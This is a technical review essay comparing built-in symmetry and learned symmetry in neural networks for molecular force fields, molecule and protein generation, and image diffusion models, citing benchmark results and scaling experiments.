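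A plain transformer can learn to predict molecular energies and forces. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, trained one on OMol25 with no graph and no rule about which atoms interact. The network first learned to predict energies and forces sorted into discrete bins, then learned the exact values. With a billion parameters, it was competitive with eSEN in accuracy on certain measures, given the same training data and compute budget. The test molecules had chemical compositions that did not occur in training.

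Kreiman and colleagues found that their transformers improved predictably with size. Curves fitted to networks of 5, 30 and 90 million parameters correctly forecast the error of one with 306 million, and the researchers expect further gains well beyond a billion. They did not fit matching curves for an equivariant network, so their results show that the two kinds of network perform about equally at one compute budget, but not which improves faster with scale.

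The transformer also learned a form of locality. In its early layers, attention weakened roughly as the inverse square of the distance between atoms and dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, about where designers of graph networks usually set a cutoff. In later layers, attention reached farther where atoms were sparse. The transformer even learned invariance to reordering, although Bigi and colleagues estimated that this would take an impossible number of transformed copies. Kreiman and colleagues would still build this invariance in, because doing so is easy.

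Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, applied a symmetry penalty to a transformer's internal features instead of its predictions. Their method, TransIP, adds a small second network T that learns how a rotation R should change the features f(m) of a molecule m. The extra loss is

‖f(Rm) − T(R, f(m))‖²

This is zero if the features of the rotated molecule can be computed from the original features and the rotation. The designer does not have to specify how the features rotate, and the transformer keeps its ordinary layers.

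After five passes over a million training molecules, a TransIP model with 14 million parameters had an average force error of 255 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström), compared with 600 for the same transformer trained with rotated copies. Its energy error was 58 meV per atom, compared with 120. With four million molecules, the two methods had similar energy errors, but TransIP still predicted forces better. TransIP's extra loss requires running each molecule through the transformer a second time, so five passes over the data take more computation with TransIP than without it. Elhag and colleagues also trained networks of up to 302 million parameters for 80 passes over the four million molecules, on 32 graphics processors. They describe TransIP's accuracy as comparable to that of leading equivariant networks.

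The most detailed comparison with eSEN is for PET, the potential that learns rotations from augmented data. Bigi and colleagues trained a 730-million-parameter version on large databases of materials and tested it on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable crystals. PET and eSEN both classified 97.7 per cent of candidates correctly. PET had a lower error on heat conduction (0.119 against 0.170) and about the same error on atomic positions (0.060 against 0.061). PET achieved these scores with averaging over a grid of rotations. Without averaging, its error on positions rose to 0.070, while its other scores changed little or not at all.

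On SPICE, a dataset of small molecules, a PET with 190 million parameters had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven test groups and lower force errors in five. eSEN had lower force errors in the other two, water and amino acids in water. For drug-like molecules from the PubChem database, PET's force error was 3.53 meV/Å and eSEN's was 4.21. PET trained for 300 passes over the data, three times as many as eSEN. Bigi and colleagues estimate that training took about the same compute for both, but they infer this from how fast the trained networks run, because eSEN's training time was not available.

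The ranking was different for the smaller versions, where eSEN had lower force errors than the 14-million-parameter PET in six of the seven groups. On the PubChem molecules, going from the small to the large version cut PET's force error by 48 per cent and eSEN's by 31 per cent. Sutton would expect this pattern, which is the reverse of the widening gap on OMol25. However, two sizes of each network are too few to determine a scaling exponent, and the two networks' sizes were not matched.

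### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict probably comes from the choice of unconstrained network. PET and the unconstrained network of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh both build in symmetry under shifts and reordering of atoms, use only nearby atoms, and have to learn rotation. But each message in their network depends on only two atoms. PET applies attention among all the links from an atom to its neighbours, so a single layer can relate many atoms at once and compute the angles between those links. GemNet-OC, which receives such angles as inputs, also had a much better exponent than the networks with two-atom messages and simple features. The exponent of 0.142 for Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained network may therefore reflect the limits of two-atom messages as much as missing symmetry.

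The results for plain transformers support the same conclusion. Those that stopped improving had 10 and 38 million parameters, whereas TransIP works with 14 million and Kreiman and colleagues fitted regular scaling curves from 5 million upwards. The earlier failures therefore came from the training method or the details of the network, not from a general inability of small transformers to learn forces. A fair test of the exponent would compare one of these stronger unconstrained networks with eSEN over a wide range of budgets.

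How compute is measured also matters, because equivariant layers do more arithmetic per parameter. A general linear map between two of GATr's groups of 16 numbers has 16 × 16 = 256 weights. Equivariance leaves nine free weights, but the layer still multiplies by all 256 entries. A network made entirely of such layers would therefore take about 6 × 256/9 ≈ 171 operations per parameter per token in training, instead of the usual six.

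In eSEN, each feature channel with orders up to 4 holds 25 numbers. Combining these with the direction to a neighbouring atom normally requires a large set of products with fixed coefficients. To reduce the work, eSEN first rotates each pair of atoms so that the line between them lies along a fixed axis, which makes most of the products zero. It then rotates the result back. Training still takes about 223 operations per parameter per token, compared with 7 for the unconstrained network.

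Scaling laws measured in operations already include this extra arithmetic, but not how efficiently a chip performs it. GATr uses many small operations that leave a graphics processor partly idle. Brehmer and colleagues found that two networks with the same nominal operation count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. The equivariant transformer's compute advantage at 10¹⁹ operations is about that large, so it may have had little or no advantage in training time. Better software could recover some of the lost efficiency.

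eSEN still predicts molecular forces more accurately than the unconstrained network when compute is measured in GPU-hours instead of operations. At 10 GPU-hours, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's fits give the unconstrained network 3.6 times eSEN's error. The gap between the scaling exponents is slightly smaller by this measure, perhaps because larger networks use the hardware more fully. Speed also matters after training, since a simulation may call the potential millions of times. Bigi and colleagues found that PET offered an excellent balance of accuracy and speed in their timings, but they warn that further tuning could favour either kind of network.

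Another possible explanation is that exact constraints make training harder, because the network cannot pass through asymmetric states that might lead to a good symmetric solution. These experiments show little sign of this. In the OMol25 tests, equivariant networks kept improving up to 12 or 16 layers, while the unconstrained one got worse with depth. However, Brehmer and colleagues suggest that standard transformers may benefit from a more mature method of setting the initial weights. They also point out that GATr is more than a standard transformer with some weights tied together, since the two use different nonlinear operations. Their comparison therefore cannot separate the constraint's effect on training from these other differences.

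The amount of training explains part of the conflict. PET and TransIP did well after many passes over their data, and each pass can present the molecules to an unconstrained network in new orientations. But 100 passes with augmentation did not raise the unconstrained network's exponent on OMol25, so extra passes are not enough if the network is otherwise weak.

A network that learns the symmetry from a large dataset can also reuse it when trained on smaller ones. Bigi and colleagues took a PET trained on OMat24, a large materials dataset, and trained it further on a dataset less than a thousandth the size. It came close to its final accuracy within 30 passes through the data, whereas a network starting from random weights needed at least 700 and had twice the error. They suggest that the pre-trained network did not have to learn rotational symmetry again. But pre-training also teaches a network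 a lot of chemistry, and they did not run the same test on an equivariant network, so it is unknown how much of the faster training comes from having already learned the symmetry.

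## Generating molecules and proteins with and without built-in geometry

A generator has more freedom than a network that predicts forces, because it can produce a molecule in any orientation. Chemists care only about the atoms' positions relative to one another. The best-known early systems nevertheless had rotational symmetry built in, and many later ones dropped it.

### The equivariant starting point

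AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It returns a single structure, so it is not strictly a generative model, but its design influenced later generative models.

Its first stage works on two tables. One contains related sequences from other organisms, which are informative because amino acids that touch tend to change together in evolution. The other lists features for every pair of amino acids. A triangle update revises the features of a pair (i, j) using those of (i, k) and (k, j), for every third amino acid k. This suits geometry because the distances among three points constrain one another. If i and j both lie 5 ångströms from k, they cannot be more than 10 ångströms apart.

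The second stage, the structure module, gives each amino acid a frame T_i, meaning a position and an orientation. Attention in this module depends on distances between points attached to the frames, and these distances stay the same when the whole protein rotates. Each layer computes a small movement ΔT_i within the amino acid's own frame, so the new frame is T_iΔT_i. If a rotation R turns every frame into RT_i, the layer produces RT_iΔT_i, which is the old result rotated, so the structure module is equivariant whatever its weights.

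Hoogeboom and colleagues brought the same principle to small molecules in 2022 with equivariant diffusion. Their model removes noise from atom types and positions together, using EGNN, one of the networks in the force-field scaling experiments. Its guarantee concerns the whole distribution of samples. Suppose the starting noise is equally likely in every orientation, and write p(x | y) for the probability of moving from a noisy state y to a cleaner state x. Equivariance means that p(Rx | Ry) = p(x | y). A rotation does not change volumes, so

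p(Rx) = ∫ p(Rx | Ry) p(Ry) dy = ∫ p(x | y) p(y) dy = p(x)

The same argument applies at every step, so the finished molecules are also equally likely in every orientation. But this condition doesn't rule out unrealistic molecules, such as one with two overlapping atoms. EGNN is also equivariant to reflections, which makes a molecule and its mirror image equally likely. This is wrong for proteins, which living things build almost entirely from left-handed amino acids.

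### What AlphaFold 3 removed and kept

AlphaFold 3 (2024) extended the system to small molecules, DNA and RNA, and replaced the structure module with a diffusion module. Each training step shifts and rotates a known structure at random, then adds noise to the raw coordinates of every atom. A transformer estimates the clean coordinates from the noisy ones and the features from the first stage. The diffusion module has no frames or equivariant layers, so it has to learn to handle rotation from the randomly rotated examples.

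Chaitanya Joshi's essay *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?* calls AlphaFold 3's new design much simpler, easier to scale and a natural fit for complexes of many kinds of molecule. But AlphaFold 3 is still highly specialized, with a first stage that takes in related sequences, builds pair features and refines them with triangle updates. *Proteina* (2025) attributes the success of its non-equivariant diffusion partly to these rich inputs.

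### Generators that removed more

Santos-Escriche and colleagues place AlphaFold 3 in a wider move from built-in symmetry to data augmentation. Several later systems removed more than it did.

Proteína, the generator researchers used to measure how quickly the symmetry error falls, learns the distribution of protein backbones without sequence input. Its transformer has up to about 400 million parameters, and optional triangle layers add about 17 million. Earlier protein generators were typically small equivariant networks, so comparing Proteína with them does not control for model size or compute.

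*SimpleFold* (2025) predicts protein structure from sequence using general-purpose transformer blocks and flow matching, without pair features or triangle updates. Its training still includes some knowledge of geometry, through a loss term that scores distances between nearby atoms. The largest version, with three billion parameters, performs competitively on standard folding tasks. This shows that the specialized layers are dispensable at this size, but it doesn't compare models with and without them at equal compute.

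*Swallowing the Bitter Pill* (Wang, Elhag and colleagues, 2023) applied Sutton's argument to small molecules. A molecule can usually twist into several stable shapes, called conformers. The paper's model, Molecular Conformer Fields (MCF), generates these shapes from the molecule's bonds, using a general-purpose transformer that removes noise from atom coordinates. It receives the bonds mainly as position codes, which describe where each atom sits in the network of bonds. The main competing method, Torsional Diffusion, has much more chemistry built in. Rule-based software supplies the local structure, and the neural network generates only the angles by which the molecule twists about its bonds.

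Torsional Diffusion and MCF were trained on the same 243,000 drug-like molecules, though not with equal compute. For an average test molecule, Torsional Diffusion came within 0.75 ångström of 72.7 per cent of the known conformers. MCF reached 79.4 per cent with 13 million parameters, 84.0 per cent with 64 million and 84.7 per cent with 242 million. On molecules of more than 100 atoms, the smallest MCF was slightly less accurate than Torsional Diffusion, but the two larger ones were more accurate. Torsional Diffusion failed completely on 25 of these 102 molecules because the software could not find their local structure.

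MCF did not have to learn much about rotation to get these results. In a test on smaller molecules, Wang and colleagues found that rotating all the training conformers the same way hardly mattered, but giving each one a different fixed rotation made the results worse. The quantum-mechanical simulations behind the data had probably left the molecules in consistent orientations, which made the task easier. When every conformer was given a new random rotation in each training pass, coverage of the known conformers fell slightly, and a larger network recovered most of the loss.

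In *Scalable Non-Equivariant 3D Molecule Generation via Rotational Alignment*, Ding and Hofmann (2025) deliberately give the training molecules a consistent orientation by learning a rotation for each one. They then train an ordinary diffusion model on the aligned data. Its sample quality was comparable to that of leading equivariant diffusion models, and training and sampling were more efficient.

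Other kinds of structure still help. In *A standard transformer and attention with linear biases for molecular conformer generation*, Gurev and Rumbell (2025) lowered the attention score between two atoms in proportion to the number of bonds separating them. Their 25-million-parameter transformer, which has no built-in rotational symmetry, beat the best earlier non-equivariant base model, which has 64 million parameters.

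### Designing new molecules

Vonessen, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *TABASCO*, trained a standard transformer to generate new molecules rather than arrange the atoms of given ones. The model outputs only atom types and coordinates, and chemistry software then works out the bonds. Their main score comes from PoseBusters, which requires a molecule to pass every check on bond lengths and angles, ring flatness, internal energy and clashes between atoms.

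*ZATOM-1* (Morehead, Cretu and colleagues, 2026) trained one transformer on both molecules and crystals. ADiT, another non-equivariant transformer, generates molecules in a compressed representation. The table compares these models on GEOM-Drugs, a collection of drug-like molecules. In the collection itself, 94 per cent of the molecules pass the checks.

| Generator | Rotation | Parameters | Pass rate in Vonessen and colleagues | Pass rate in Morehead and colleagues | Seconds per 1,000 molecules |
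|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQGAT-diff | Built in | 12 million | 84% | 59.7% | 4,311 |
| SemlaFlow | Built in | 22 million | 88% | 87.5% | 201 |
| ADiT | Learned | 150 million | 86% | 85.3% | 521 |
| TABASCO | Learned | 59 million | 92% | 91.6% | 20 |
| Zatom-1 | Learned | 80 million | – | 94.1% | – |

TABASCO and SemlaFlow were trained on the same dataset, but Vonessen and colleagues ran the released versions of the other models and did not match training compute. Zatom-1 was also trained on crystals, so neither its data nor its compute matched SemlaFlow's. The two pass rates for EQGAT-diff differ by 24 points, far more than TABASCO's lead over SemlaFlow, so small gaps between papers are weak evidence of which model is better. These mismatches are much less likely to account for the difference in speed.

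Zatom-1's lead over TABASCO is also doubtful. Zatom-1 took about 2,700 GPU-hours to train, compared with 144 for TABASCO, and fewer of its molecules passed a basic test of chemical validity (93.6 per cent against 97.6). On a score that combines this test with PoseBusters, TABASCO is slightly ahead, at 89.4 per cent to 88.1.

Vonessen and colleagues also tested which parts of TABASCO matter, using a version with 15 million parameters and a pass rate of 91 per cent. When they trained it without random rotations, the symmetry error rose considerably but the pass rate was still 90 per cent, so a generator can evidently make good molecules without treating all orientations alike. Removing the position codes lowered the pass rate to 70 per cent. These codes follow the order of atoms in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string, where atoms that are neighbours in the molecule often appear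 close together. TABASCO therefore still depends on a chemical ordering, although it has no built-in rotational symmetry.

A model can also achieve a high pass rate by copying its training data. On QM9, a dataset of very small molecules, 99 per cent of the molecules from this version of TABASCO passed the checks, but only 32 per cent were absent from the training set. For SemlaFlow, 95 per cent passed and 99 per cent were absent from the training set. Vonessen and colleagues find TABASCO's low novelty unsurprising because QM9 comes from a systematic list of possible small molecules. On GEOM-Drugs, the two models' molecules were equally novel.

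Zatom-1 had a similar problem with crystals. Only 0.36 per cent of the crystals generated by its basic version were new, distinct and close to stable, compared with 8.5 per cent for DiffCSP, a smaller model with built-in symmetry. Morehead and colleagues then penalised large weights and stopped after a fifth of the usual training, which raised Zatom-1's share to 21.7 per cent. Here the training procedure made far more difference than whether symmetry was built in or learned.

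Cretu, Abrudan and colleagues (*Zatom-2*, 2026) scaled the approach to about five million structures and 270 million parameters, but restored some built-in structure. Part of the network attends only to nearby atoms, and attention uses features for each pair of atoms. They also adapted TransIP's extra loss for learning rotation, and found that it made accurate force prediction possible. When trained on GEOM-Drugs, Zatom-2 had a pass rate of 91.5 per cent, about the same as TABASCO's, though compute was again not matched.

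Its clearest success was transferring to proteins. Cretu and colleagues trained it further on about 2,000 protein domains of 50 to 128 amino acids, then used it to generate longer backbones of 129 to 256. Of these, 74.8 per cent were designable, meaning that some amino-acid sequence should fold into them. Without the earlier training on molecules and materials, the figure was 67.8 per cent. RFdiffusion3, a specialised protein generator trained on the same domains, reached 54.0 per cent, although it did slightly better at the lengths seen in training. RFdiffusion3 has a similar transformer design, so the test measures the value of broad pre-training, not of built-in symmetry.

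### Clashes, strained molecules and wrong handedness

Clashing atoms are TABASCO's most common fault. In tests by Morehead and colleagues, 94.3 per cent of its molecules passed the clash check, while more than 99 per cent passed each of the other checks. SemlaFlow, which has rotational symmetry built in, did worse on clashes, at 92.0 per cent, so building in that symmetry does not prevent them. Vonessen and colleagues trace most of TABASCO's violations to small errors in atom positions that build up near the end of sampling.

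Their repair applies only to the last hundredth of denoising. For each pair of atoms, a program looks up the smallest distance L_ij and the largest distance U_ij that chemistry allows. If the actual distance d_ij is above U_ij, the program adds (d_ij − U_ij)² to a penalty, and if it is below L_ij, the program adds (L_ij − d_ij)². It then moves the atoms slightly to reduce the total penalty. For the 15-million-parameter model, this raised the pass rate from 91 to 94 per cent but made sampling seven times slower. It also increased strain, the extra energy of a molecule bent out of its relaxed shape, from 14 to 19. A conventional physics program that relaxes the finished molecule achieved the same pass rate more quickly and reduced strain to about 5.

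In one test, MCF's lowest-energy conformers were more accurate than Torsional Diffusion's, with an error of 0.04 kilocalories per mole against 0.13. But its error for the average energy of a set of conformers was about three times as large as Torsional Diffusion's (0.68 against 0.22), because it also generated some strained, implausible high-energy shapes. In a smaller test with more samples per molecule, MCF did better overall.

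PoseBusters misses many problems of this kind because it rejects a molecule for its energy only when that energy is more than 100 times a typical value. A stricter test is to calculate the forces on the generated atoms with a pretrained potential. Cretu and colleagues did this for models trained on the varied molecules of OMol25. The average force was 1.3 electronvolts per ångström in the data and 29.5 in molecules from Zatom-1, which suggests that Zatom-1 placed many atoms badly. In molecules from Zatom-2, the average was again 1.3. Zatom-2's network receives the intended average force as an input during training, which helps it distinguish relaxed structures from distorted ones.

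Wrong handedness is harder to repair by moving atoms a little, because a molecule cannot turn smoothly into its mirror image without passing through strained shapes. AlphaFold 3's developers reported that 4.4 per cent of its predictions on a benchmark of proteins with bound molecules had the wrong handedness, even though the network received the correct form as an input and the ranking of its predictions penalised such errors. The ranking also penalised overlapping atoms, which reduced the number of overlaps but did not eliminate them. Equivariance to rotations alone would allow a network to distinguish the two mirror-image forms but would not ensure that it produced the right one.

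Building in symmetry does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs either. In *Pearl*, Dobles, Jovic and colleagues (2025) point out that experimental protein structures are scarce and cover some targets much better than others, so models tend to memorise common structures instead of learning rules that transfer.

### The best results for equivariant generators

Pearl, a system from Genesis Molecular AI, predicts how a drug-like molecule binds to a protein. Its overall design resembles AlphaFold 3's, but its diffusion module is equivariant. The two models were compared on the benchmark Runs N' Poses, with five attempts per case. Pearl placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position, in a physically valid form, in 85.2 per cent of cases, and AlphaFold 3 did so in 74.4 per cent. Dropping the validity requirement raised Pearl's score by only 0.7 percentage points, so nearly all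 its accurate predictions were also physically valid.

This is a strong result for a system with built-in symmetry, but equivariance cannot fully explain it. Dobles and colleagues also added a large set of synthetic complexes, made with physics-based methods, and let the system take related structures as templates. They found that accuracy rose with the amount of synthetic data. Pearl even uses data augmentation alongside its equivariant layers.

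Morehead and colleagues made the closest comparison by building Platom-1, an equivariant counterpart to Zatom-1. Platom-1 represents each molecule as seen from 12 viewpoints, related by the rotations of a tetrahedron, and shares weights among them. Its equivariance is guaranteed only for those 12 rotations, so it also trains on randomly rotated examples to learn the rest. Both models trained only on QM9. Platom-1, with 23 million parameters, generated chemically valid molecules 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for Zatom-1, which has 80 million parameters. Each model generated 10,000 samples, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

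Platom-1 and Zatom-1 had equal data in this test, but Platom-1 used roughly twice as much training compute in total. It does about 3.5 times as much arithmetic per example, but reached its best result after 249 passes through the data, compared with 399 for Zatom-1. A 300-million-parameter Zatom-1, which uses about as much compute per example as Platom-1, matched Platom-1's score of 95.2 per cent after also training on crystals.

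Platom-1 could not learn from the crystals because their representation gave its equivariant layers no directional information. Zatom-1 describes a crystal by the lengths and angles of its repeating cell and by positions relative to that cell, and these numbers stay the same when the crystal rotates. Morehead and colleagues plan to try ordinary coordinates for both kinds of data.

Frank, Ripken and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers*, tested the effect of built-in symmetry by changing only the attention layers and positional encodings of one conformer generator. One version used absolute coordinates, another used the differences between coordinates, which stay the same when the whole molecule is shifted, and a third used fully equivariant attention. Exact symmetry could make the samples more accurate, but training and sampling then took more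 compute. The simpler versions remained competitive and improved as they were made larger.

### Joshi's case for choosing by problem

Joshi, who helped to develop ADiT, favours built-in symmetry for simulating how atoms move, because data are often limited and the energy must vary smoothly and correctly with position. He expects designers of diffusion models to move away from built-in symmetry when data are plentiful. He argues that a denoiser can give different answers for two orientations of the same noisy input with little harm, if both answers are plausible molecules. Physical assumptions also matter less for the noisy states, because these are not physical structures. Standard transformers run efficiently on current chips, so they can be trained for many more passes over the data with the same compute.

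TABASCO's results without random rotations support Joshi's point about orientation. His advice on simulation is less well supported, because PET, a potential that learns rotation from examples, performs well. He became less sure that smooth energies require equivariant layers after developers of another such potential replied to him. He also expects symmetry under reordering of atoms to remain important, but TABASCO improved when its position codes broke that symmetry.

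Erik Bekkers of the University of Amsterdam challenged the advice on generators. His group found that equivariant denoisers scaled better than unconstrained ones with the same number of parameters. Joshi answered that it would be more practical to compare models at equal arithmetic or training time. Platom-1 has a clear advantage over Zatom-1 when they are compared by number of parameters or passes through the data, but much of that advantage may disappear at equal compute. Which model to use also depends on which resource is scarce. Someone with a small, fixed set of molecules and spare computing time has good reason to prefer Platom-1, while someone who needs millions of candidates quickly would gain more from TABASCO's speed.

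## Image generators: whether locality has to be built in

A diffusion model that minimised its training loss exactly would only reproduce its training images. Real image generators produce new pictures, so something must prevent them from reaching that minimum. One proposed cause is architecture, since the early generators were convolutional, which built in locality and symmetry under shifts. Another is that neighbouring pixels in the training images are strongly correlated. If this correlation is the main cause, a generic network can learn locality from the images, and designers don't need to build it in.

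### Why a perfect denoiser only copies

Write the noisy picture made from a training image x_j as x = a·x_j + σε, where σ² = 1 − a², and suppose that the network predicts the clean image. If w_j is the probability that x came from x_j, the expected squared error of an output f is Σ w_j‖f − x_j‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ w_j(f − x_j) = 0. The probabilities add up to one, and the noise is Gaussian, so

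f = Σ w_j x_j,  w_j = exp(−‖x − a x_j‖²/2σ²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x − a x_k‖²/2σ²)

This is the optimal denoiser. It is a weighted average of the training images, and the images closest to the noisy picture count most.

Suppose the training set has two images of four pixels each, one white (every pixel 1) and one black (every pixel −1). The noisy picture is (0.9, −0.3, 0.4, 0.2) and a is 0.6, so σ² is 0.64. The squared distance from the noisy picture is 1.10 to the scaled white image and 3.98 to the scaled black one. Dividing these by −2σ² and taking exponentials gives 0.42 and 0.045. Scaled to sum to 1, these become weights of 0.905 for the white image and 0.095 for the black one. The output is the weighted average of the two images, which is 0.905 − 0.095 = 0.81 at every pixel, a light grey.

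For the same noisy picture at a higher noise level, with a = 0.1, the weights would be 0.56 and 0.44, and the output would be close to the average of the two images. At a lower noise level, with a = 0.9, the white image would have more than 80,000 times the weight of the black one. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes how this creates feedback during generation. Each step moves the sample towards the training image with the largest weight, which increases that image's weight and its influence on the next step, until the sample is an exact copy of it.

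### The explanation from architecture

Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser that obeys the two constraints of a convolutional network, locality and symmetry under shifts. It is again a weighted average, but computed separately for each pixel. The denoiser compares the window around the pixel with patches of the same size from the training images, then averages the central pixels of those patches, giving more weight to closer matches.

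Shift symmetry alone would allow only shifted copies of training images. Locality alone lets different parts of a picture come from different training images, but each patch has to stay in its original place. With both constraints, a patch from any position in any training image can appear anywhere in the new picture.

The four-pixel example shows the effect of locality if the window is a single pixel. For the first pixel, 0.9, the denoiser gives white a weight of 0.84 and moves the pixel towards white. For the second, −0.3, it gives white a weight of only 0.36 and moves the pixel towards black. The result can be a mixture that is not in the training set. Kamb and Ganguli use the same two training images with windows of 3 × 3 pixels. A finished picture can then be any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 square around it, which allows stripes two pixels wide but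 not a single black pixel on white. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

They tested the theory on small convolutional networks trained on digits, clothing, faces and the varied 32 × 32 pixel photographs in CIFAR-10. The theory has one adjustable quantity, the window size at each noise level, which they measured from the trained networks. The window shrinks during generation to less than about 5 pixels. Given the same starting noise, the theory predicted the networks' individual pictures with a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96 (1 is a perfect match), depending on the network and dataset.

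The theory also reproduced typical mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late steps, the windows are so small that the denoiser determines each part of the garment without information about how many legs the rest has.

Adding attention removes the built-in locality. For a network with both convolution and attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the optimal denoiser's 0.48. The network often seemed to turn the theory's patchwork into a coherent object on a smoother background.

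### The explanation from data

The convolutional theory takes its window sizes from trained networks, so it cannot explain why the windows are small. Many convolutional generators could in principle use the whole picture to generate each pixel. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) traces the small windows to correlations between pixels.

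They start from the best denoiser that is a linear function of the noisy image, known as the Wiener filter. For images with an average of zero plus noise of variance σ², it is

W = U diag(λ_i²/(λ_i² + σ²)) Uᵀ

The columns of U are the principal components of the training images, the patterns along which they vary, and λ_i² is the variance along the i-th. The filter keeps patterns that are strong relative to the noise and suppresses the others.

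A two-pixel example shows, without any assumption about the network, why this filter is local. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Their principal components are their sum and their difference, with variances 1.9 and 0.1. If the noise variance is 1, the filter multiplies these components by 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 and 0.1/1.1 = 0.09. Converted back to pixels, the estimate of the first pixel is 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. For a distant pixel with a correlation of only 0.1, the second weight drops to 0.025. If the noise variance falls to 0.01, even the close neighbour's weight drops to 0.04, so the filter uses a smaller neighbourhood when there is less noise.

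Lukoianov and colleagues then measured how strongly each output pixel of trained networks responds to each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, output pixels in a convolutional network and a transformer responded to similar neighbourhoods of input pixels, which resembled the Wiener filter's. On centred photographs of faces, the pattern of responses depended on the output pixel's position and followed correlations across the face, such as those between the eyes.

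In their most direct test, they changed the data but kept the architecture. They added a letter W to every CIFAR-10 training image, each in a single random colour. This left the average image unchanged but made all the pixels in the W correlated. A convolutional network trained on these images developed a W-shaped response at low noise levels, where its response would otherwise have been local. Convolution had not prevented the network from learning a dependence between distant pixels.

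They also built a new theory that averages training images, as Kamb and Ganguli's does, but takes each pixel's neighbourhood from the Wiener filter. They compared it with several alternatives, including the method in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024), which derives patch shapes from a trained network's responses. The table shows how well each method predicted the output of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

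| Method | Source of the neighbourhood | Average r² |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal denoiser | None, compares whole images | −0.55 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | Square windows fitted to the network | 0.30 |
| Wiener filter | Pixel correlations | 0.41 |
| *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* | Patches measured from the network | 0.52 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | Pixel correlations | 0.59 |
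| Same network, trained from other random weights | – | 0.85 |

Kamb and Ganguli's theory scored about 0.90 on CIFAR-10 in their own tests, compared with 0.30 in the table. Lukoianov and colleagues wrote their own version of it and fitted it to a different network, so the lower score is weak evidence against the earlier result. The W experiment is better evidence that locality comes from the data. The new theory falls well short of the 0.85 that a second training run achieves, so pixel correlations leave much of what the networks do unexplained.

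### What architecture still decides

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, find both explanations insufficient. They trained variants of a U-Net, the standard convolutional design for diffusion, on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. A U-Net shrinks the picture in several stages, so that distant parts fit within the same filter, and then enlarges it. With the usual three stages, the network produced fairly realistic new faces. With four it mostly copied training images, and with two its faces were badly distorted. Reducing the number of features per layer made the faces blurry, even though each output pixel could still depend on the same area of the picture.

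All these runs used the same data, so the data's statistics cannot explain the differences. Levine and Weiss also prove that a linear denoiser can only generate samples from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data. A Wiener filter would therefore generate the same pictures for any two datasets with the same mean and covariance, however different the datasets look.

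*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) instead emphasises that diffusion models with different architectures often turn the same starting noise into nearly identical pictures, even when they train on non-overlapping parts of a dataset. A thousand images is a very small training set, so the two findings are compatible if architecture matters most when data are scarce, as Welling's argument about bias and variance would suggest. Neither paper tests this by varying the amount of data.

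Niedoba and colleagues also improved three earlier patch theories by replacing sharp-edged patches with a weight for each pixel, fitted to a trained network. The improvement was largest for square patches. Locality in trained networks evidently has softer edges than a fixed window.

Transformers can also learn locality. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) found that a transformer attended mainly to nearby positions when it was trained on enough images to generalise well. However, according to *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, any purely local denoiser must fail during a short interval of the generation process. The paper suggests using a network that processes the whole image for that interval and small local networks for the rest.

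### From U-Nets to transformers

Designers meanwhile moved away from convolution for practical reasons. Early diffusion models such as ADM were U-Nets that worked directly on pixels, which took a lot of computation. Latent diffusion reduced the computation by having the diffusion model generate a smaller grid of numbers, called latents, instead of pixels. An autoencoder, trained beforehand, compresses pictures into latents and turns latents back into pictures. In 2022, the diffusion transformer (DiT) replaced the U-Net with a transformer that processes the latent grid as a sequence of small patches.

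Researchers usually test image generators on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and score them by Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID measures how much real and generated images differ in the mean and covariance of their features, as computed by a pretrained classifier. A lower score is better.

In *Back to Basics*, Li and He (2025) removed the autoencoder and gave a plain transformer the raw pixels. Their model, JiT ("Just image Transformers"), cuts a 256 × 256 picture into 256 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each a list of 768 numbers. Earlier attempts with such large patches had failed badly, and Li and He traced the failure to what the network was trained to predict.

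Most diffusion models predict the noise, or a velocity that mixes noise and data. Noise varies independently in all 768 numbers of a patch, so to predict it a network has to carry all of them through its layers. Real patches vary in far fewer ways, so a network that predicts the clean image can discard the rest. With a transformer 768 features wide, predicting the clean image gave an FID of 8.62, while predicting velocity gave 96.53 and predicting noise gave 372.38. On smaller images with 48 numbers per patch, all three scores were between 3.46 and 3.63.

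Li and He also improved results by first passing each patch's 768 numbers through a narrower layer inside the network. Widths from 32 to 512 improved the FID by up to about 1.3. The prediction target and the narrow layer both encode the assumption that images vary in relatively few ways, but this assumption also applies to many other kinds of data. Li and He hope the method will carry over to proteins, molecules and weather, for which a good autoencoder can be hard to design.

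The next table gives results that Li and He collected for 256 × 256 images. Compute is counted in billions of operations for one pass through the generator, excluding the autoencoder. SiD2 works on pixels in a hierarchy that starts from smaller patches, and RAE is a later latent transformer.

| Model | Works on | Parameters | Compute | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM-G | Pixels, U-Net | 559 million | 1,120 | 7.72 |
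| SiD2, cheaper version | Pixels, hierarchy | – | 137 | 1.73 |
| SiD2, costlier version | Pixels, hierarchy | – | 653 | 1.38 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Latents | 724 million | 119 | 2.27 |
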